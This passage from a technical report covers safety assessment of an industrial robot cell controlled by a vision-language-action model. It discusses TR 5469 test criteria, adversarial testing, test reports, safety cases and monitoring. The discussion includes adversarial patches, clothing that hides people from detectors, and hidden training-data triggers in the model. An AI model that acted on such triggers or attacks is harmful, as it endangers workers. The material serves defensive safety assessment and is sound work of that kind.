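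A safe radius also doesn't show that the network's original answer was correct. If the network fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair in one image, a large radius means that it will also miss the person in slightly altered versions of that image. The tester therefore still needs correctly labelled images that represent the people and conditions in the cell.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini described a more general limit of proofs: a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. A proof about pixel values doesn't cover a loose camera. Littlewood and Strigini added in 2011 that nobody systematically collects evidence of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

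Limits on the VLA's motion are often easier to prove with conventional software than by verifying the network. It may be infeasible to prove that a network with billions of parameters never commands more than 1 m/s, but a few lines of code that clip every command to 1 m/s guarantee the same limit for all images. Verifying the network itself makes more sense for a small network, such as a person detector, whose yes-or-no answer conventional software cannot check.

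### What TR 5469 asks for

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, sets four criteria for the data that developers use to test a model:

- **a)** Every safety-relevant scenario from the risk assessment has corresponding data.
- **b)** The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
- **c)** The data for each situation are large and diverse enough.
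- **d)** Results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group.

Adversarial testing and safe radii belong to criterion d) and can't make up for a gap in the other three criteria. For example, if the test data contain no oily parts, a search around the images of dry parts may never reach an image of an oily one.

Annex C.5 divides the techniques for robustness into three levels, each of which includes the levels below it. The annex mostly quotes a guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology.

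| Level | Techniques added | Evidence an assessor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularisation, cross-validation, randomised training, trying different model sizes | Results on data held back from training |
| Middle | Adversarial training, smoothing, tests that generate or detect adversarial examples | Counterexamples, or a search that found none |
| High | Evaluation of the maximum safe radius, formally checked robust training and smoothing | A proven distance around particular inputs |

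Several of these techniques are training methods and provide no evidence on their own. Regularisation, for instance, is meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, but an assessor needs a test result to know whether it worked. The annex gives no minimum radius, search budget or pass mark, and it does not link its levels to SILs.

The ranking is reasonable in that a proof about small changes is stronger evidence than a failed search for harmful ones. It could mislead a reader who takes "high" to mean high integrity, because a network could have a proven safe radius around every test image and still miss one person in ten. The high level is also the hardest to reach with large networks. TR 5469 calls the numerical evaluation of a safe radius "an emerging discipline".

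Clause 9.4 deals with failure rates separately. It lists importance sampling as one way to choose test scenarios, and says that the size of a test database for detecting people should follow from target failure rates and confidence intervals. The first formula requires 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss probability below one in a thousand. Three thousand frames of one person walking past would count as only one encounter.

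### Do these tests matter if an independent system stops the robot?

An engineer could object that adversarial tests of the VLA are irrelevant to safety. In the example cell, the assessor already assumes that the VLA may command any motion, so finding a new way to make it command an unsafe motion does not change the assessment.

This objection is largely right about contact between the moving arm and a person. An integrator who has sized the zone for the longest stopping time and assumed that people enter it often gains little from learning that OpenVLA fails in 81% of attacked runs. The testing budget would be better spent on testing the scanner's settings.

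Failures may raise the demand rate, but this matters mainly if the design relies on people stepping in only rarely. The example cell does not rely on that.

The case for adversarial testing is much stronger if a safety function includes a learned sensor. If the camera network triggers the stop, a jacket pattern that hides its wearer from the network causes a dangerous failure of the safety function itself, and nothing downstream corrects it. TR 5469 warns that hardware faults and ordinary sensor noise may also shift a model's output considerably, so an attacker isn't necessary. For such a network, adversarial tests are among the most relevant evidence an assessor can request.

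Hazards that no safety function monitors, such as thrown parts, are another reason to test the VLA. For thrown parts, the useful test searches for the fastest release rather than for failed tasks. If it finds a release at 1 m/s towards the open side of the cell, the integrator can add a screen that catches the part. The screen also catches parts from similar releases that the search missed.

An integrator would first use the risk assessment to identify the hazards whose control depends on a learned component, then test for those hazards. TR 5469 supports this order, since it advises evaluating an attack's net effect on functional safety before deciding on countermeasures. Most published attack studies report failed tasks, so an integrator can rarely use their results directly.

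### What a test report has to state

An assessor who receives only "the policy withstood 10,000 attacks" can't use the result. The report needs at least the following details, with possible entries for a test of the example cell:

| Detail | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and related hazard | The arm never releases a part at more than 0.5 m/s (thrown parts) |
| Version | θ, the starting noise *z*, drivers, libraries and camera model |
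| Permitted conditions | Approved instructions, parts and range of light |
| What counts as a failure, and who decides | Release speed from joint sensors, independent of the VLA |
| Attacker's access and permitted changes | Full access to θ, one printed patch up to 18 cm square |
| How the tester chose the inputs | Search algorithm, starting images and random seeds, or the distributions *p* and *q* |
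| Budget and stopping rule | 500 starting images, 10,000 steps each, fixed in advance |
| Check on the search | Found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses |
| Results with and without the attack | All runs, including invalid ones, with the reasons |
| Safety functions during the test | Speed limit active, scanner stop inactive |
| Simulator | Comparison with real runs, and the tolerance |

Testers should set the stopping rule before the test. Otherwise, they could stop a search just before it succeeds, or extend an ordinary trial until the numbers look good. TR 5469 lists predetermined stopping criteria and independently reviewed results among the compliance criteria for its warehouse vehicle.

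A safety assessment needs a careful definition of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two missed interventions. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

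It can also be hard to tell which decisions were errors. If the monitor brakes and no collision occurs, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The tester then has to estimate what would have happened without braking, using the recorded data and a model of how the other road users would have behaved. The same problem arises in a robot cell whenever a supervisor changes the policy's command, so the log should contain both the original and changed commands.

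If developers retrain the policy on the failures from a test, they need a new search for failures and a new report. Testing the new version against the old adversarial patch checks only that patch. The images used for retraining can't serve as test data again, because the policy has learned the correct responses to them.

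## How can the evidence be combined into a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the example cell, it has to connect the PFH of the scanner stop, the stop tests, the security zones and the tests of the VLA. Even if each of these is sound on its own, a hazard that none of them covers can go unnoticed.

### Prescribed techniques and required arguments

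IEC 61508-3 mostly specifies which techniques engineers should use, while UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires them to argue that what they did is enough. Its first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), sets criteria for judging a safety case. It mandates no overall design process, though it does require a few specific items, such as a hazard log.

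Prescribing techniques works well when a standards committee knows from experience which ones prevent errors. An assessor can then check that each was used, and any two products rated SIL 2 will have been through similar work. There is little such experience with learned components, and several of the usual techniques are much less useful for them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) explains that the applications are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so it concentrates on helping developers build a safety argument for each project.

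A safety argument is harder to assess than compliance with a coding standard. Anyone with the right training can check compliance, but judging whether the argument holds takes expertise in both safety and machine learning, and two competent assessors may disagree.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the arm stops within half a second". The evidence might be 50 measured stops, and the argument explains why they support the claim, for instance because the arm was carrying its heaviest load at full speed.

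Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists GSN's six main elements: goals (the claims), strategies (ways to split a goal into smaller ones), solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, where the defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. For the stopping claim, a defeater could be a stop that took 0.6 s, a faulty timer, or a test on a different model of arm. The integrator can answer a defeater with evidence, change the cell, narrow the claim, or record the defeater as a remaining risk that someone has to accept.

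### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages, each ending with a template for the corresponding piece of argument. AMLAS suits the camera network that might replace the example cell's scanner better than it suits the VLA, because it mainly covers supervised learning from a fixed dataset.

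1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. The network might have to detect anyone who enters the zone early enough for the arm to stop. If a conventional scanner covered the same zone, the requirement could be weaker.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns this into something measurable, covering both performance and robustness. The network might have to find a person in at least one of any three consecutive images, in every pose and across a stated range of light.
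3. **Data.** The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Completeness is difficult: in one AMLAS example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and log the reasons for their choices.
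5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both. Their data should push the model to its breaking point, and the developers must not see them.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the real system, tests it in realistic scenarios, and designs the system to tolerate the errors it expects. It repeats this stage for every update.

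Adversarial tests belong in stage 5, and stage 6 includes adversarial behaviour among the causes of bad inputs that the system has to handle. Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical of robustness results that nobody can relate to the real world. They note that proving a network tolerates small changes to the pixels of one image shows little about how it copes with rain.

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements and acceptable risk as inputs. A team could therefore complete all six of its stages and still not know whether the camera network meets PL d.

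### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

The three documents differ mainly in how much of the system they cover:

| | AMLAS | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One learned component | A whole autonomous vehicle, with the services and infrastructure its safety relies on | The AI elements of a road vehicle's on-board systems |
| Hazard analysis | An input from elsewhere | Included | An input from elsewhere |
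| Main change for an industrial robot | Requirements for sequences of motion | Prompts about grippers, workpieces and people working nearby | Links to machinery standards in place of automotive ones |

UL 4600 is the closest to what the example cell needs because it covers everything that affects safety. However, its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, whereas a worker steps into the example cell about once an hour. The standard includes physical attacks such as damage to sensors but leaves most information security to a separate plan. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

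According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 also sets no acceptable level of risk, and later product standards are expected to adapt it to particular uses. A version for robots could take its levels for safety functions from ISO 10218 and add criteria only for the remaining hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two automotive standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a robot version could use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 instead. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that fails to recognise an unusual pedestrian. A VLA is most likely to cause harm through this second kind of failure, but machinery has no obvious equivalent of ISO 21448, so the writers of a robot version would have to adapt its material.

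### Published safety cases for learned control

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning. They replaced the fixed datasets with plans for training and testing, and tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. A verification team tested the trained policy from random starting positions and from positions close to the obstacle:

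| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before its energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the policy failed two requirements near the obstacle and that the team should go back to stage 3. This is a good result for the method, since the policy would have passed if the team had used only the random tests.

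A reviewer could still raise several defeaters. There were too few trials for either success rate to show whether the true rate is above 60%. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the tests report an average, so many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 15.5. In the formal model, the paper's definitions also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the requirement as written is that the vehicle crash at least 60% of the time. The reported results suggest a misprint, but a formal check can look just as rigorous when it tests the wrong property.

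In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives a car in a simulator. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use within that simulator. Much of the argument concerns whether SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in nine situations, such as changing lanes or reversing. They leave adversarial instructions to future work, which is a large omission given how often the attacks in RoboJailBench got a model to accept harmful requests. The example cell doesn't need a claim about rejecting dangerous instructions if operators can choose only from a menu of assessed instructions.

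Two other safety cases cover small or partial systems. Imrie and colleagues describe a 2024 case for a learned controller on the QCar, a physical vehicle made by Quanser. The case applied three of the AMLAS stages after the controller had been built. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS, which calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence, to a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake but doesn't control motion. There seems to be no published safety case for a learned policy on an industrial arm.

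### A safety case for the example cell

The top claim needs limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that a claim about a robot that handles objects should specify the robot, gripper, sensors, form of the actions, workspace and types of object. For the example cell, the claim could be:

*The cell exposes nobody to intolerable risk while this arm and gripper load the approved parts, on approved instructions, with the approved version of the VLA and its camera, in this workspace.*

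The integrator can then split it into three branches. This table gives a few of the claims in each:

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safety functions | The arm stands still before anyone who enters the zone can reach it | PFH of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, stop tests, check of the zone | The VLA picks up something heavier than the load in the stop tests | Repeat the tests at the most the gripper can lift |
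| Unmonitored hazards | No thrown part hits anyone | Calculation of how far a part can fly | The arm exceeds its speed limit briefly before it brakes | Make the zone deeper |
| Unmonitored hazards | The machine that the arm loads never ejects a badly seated part | The machine starts only when its clamp has closed | The clamp can close on a crooked part | Search for such placements |
| Unmonitored hazards | Nobody picks up a hot part | A temperature sensor locks the tray | The sensor reports through the production server, which an attacker could reach | Wire the sensor directly to the lock |
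| Security | Nobody can change a safety function over the network | Firewall tests, checksums | A technician's laptop carries malware | Compare the settings after every connection |
| Security | An attack on the VLA creates no hazard that the other branches leave open | Those claims hold for any VLA output | Nobody thought of some hazard | Open |

Feng and colleagues warn that assessing safety and security separately can miss risks that arise between the two, as the hot-part row illustrates. A safety engineer might approve the sensor without asking how its signal travels, while a security engineer might protect only the scanner and its controller.

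The claim about thrown parts shows how defeaters can change the design. A part released at 1 m/s lands about half a metre away, and people are at least 0.8 m from the arm's reach while it moves normally, so the part seems to fall short of them. But if the speed function takes 0.1 s to react and the arm can accelerate at 2.5 m/s², the arm could reach 1.25 m/s before it brakes, and a part released 1.2 m above the floor could fly 0.64 m. A worker who walked in as the arm released the part would cover about 0.8 m before it landed, and could walk into it.

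Making the zone 0.64 m deeper and having the protective stop hold the gripper shut would deal with both problems. The part could still bounce or roll further. The integrator might accept that risk for a small plastic part but not for a glass bottle.

An integrator can also write the safety case before building the cell. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a similar early case for an AI coding agent. Its conclusion is only that a full case would be possible once the specified controls are in place and the evidence meets its objectives, not that the agent is already safe to deploy. A factory could use an early case to decide whether to pay for the VLA trials.

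### Where adversarial results enter

In the example cell, an adversarial search mostly tests defeaters. How much it adds depends on whether the claim relies on the VLA:

| Defeater | What a search adds | State |
|---|---|---|
| Some scene makes the VLA command too high a speed | Nothing, because the case assumes that this will happen | Answered by the speed function |
| The arm can release a part faster than 1.25 m/s | One faster release refutes the calculation | Answered if the speed function passes validation |
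| The clamp can close on a crooked part | Each placement that fools the clamp reveals a design fault | Open until the integrator corrects the clamp and searches again |
| A printed patch makes the arm drop parts all day | An estimate of how many more visits to expect | Answered up to the visit rate that the design allows |
| The training data contain a hidden trigger | Very little, because the tester would have to guess the trigger | Open for the VLA's behaviour |

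The search for crooked placements is probably the most useful, because that claim depends on the VLA's behavior and a physical fix is available. A clamp that measures the part's position would make the claim independent of the VLA and would also cover placements caused by a hidden trigger.

If the camera network replaced the scanner, adversarial results would belong in the first branch. The defeater "some clothing hides its wearer from the network" would then cast doubt on the argument for the protective stop. Failing to find such clothing would not rule out the defeater, but the integrator could address it by keeping the scanner.

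### Monitoring and repeat tests

A safety case can become false after approval, as parts, people and software change. UL 4600 requires developers to watch for this with safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a way to collect counter-evidence throughout a product's life. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as pedestrians that one sensor misses, from lagging ones, such as collisions.

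Leading indicators matter more in the example cell, because nobody should wait for an injury. Each should belong to a particular claim:

- **Stopping time.** The safety controller times every protective stop. At one visit an hour, this gives 6,000 measurements a year. A stop longer than half a second contradicts the first claim in the case, so the cell stays out of service until someone finds the cause.
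- **Visits per shift.** If the trial averaged eight visits in an eight-hour shift, 16 or more would occur by chance in only about one shift in 120. A count that high is a good reason to look for a change in the parts, the light or the policy.
- **Speed trips.** Ordinary software should keep the arm just below the limit, so every trip of the speed function means that this software has failed or that someone has changed it.

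Changes that the factory makes itself need a list of tests to repeat, agreed in advance:

| Change | Repeat | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the VLA | Search for crooked placements, trial of the visit rate | Stop tests, speed limit |
| New part | Risk assessment, flight distance, clamp tests, trial of the VLA | Stop tests, if the part is within the tested load |
| New lamps or VLA camera | Placement search and visit-rate trial | Stop tests, speed limit |
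| Scanner moved | Check of the zone, stop tests | Tests of the VLA |
| New published attack | The searches it could affect | Claims that hold for any VLA output |

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that reinforcing a model with common cases can make it worse at rare ones that still occur. In the example cell, retraining the VLA on a month of production data from ordinary parts could make it worse at handling oily ones, so every new version should be tested on the same rare cases as the last.

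That advice conflicts with the AMLAS rule that developers must not see the verification data, because developers learn something about the data from the results each time a new version is tested. The verification team can keep some rare cases fixed for comparison and replace others before each test.

### Confirmation bias and comparability

The most common criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined the work on its safety case.

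A long argument can also be less certain than it looks. If the top claim depends on ten independent sub-claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

Independent review is the usual safeguard, and UL 4600 requires it. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, says the independent assessor can work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team do the detailed technical assessment. This arrangement could easily miss a shared assumption like the one behind the Nimrod case.

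Another reply is to make defeaters compulsory, so that authors have to write down how they might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides generic defeaters, which makes it harder for authors to choose only easy ones. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, how the team responded, what risk remains and what should reopen it. They warn that poor records let developers game an audit and project false confidence. They have shown that the cards work in two case studies, but not yet that the cards reduce bias.

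Integrators can plant weaknesses to test a review of the safety case, as they can to test a search. An integrator could put ten errors into a copy of the case, such as a stop test run with an empty gripper, and count how many the reviewers find.

Making safety cases comparable is harder. Two integrators can define "safe enough" differently, split the claim differently and choose different tests. UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to publish the case, and the assessment report covers only how far the case meets the standard. Buyers can compare the PL of two scanner stops, but they have no such grade for two arguments about thrown parts. A robot version of UL 4600 could help by requiring a short public summary that lists the limits of the top claim, the PL of each safety function, the indicators and their thresholds, and every open defeater.
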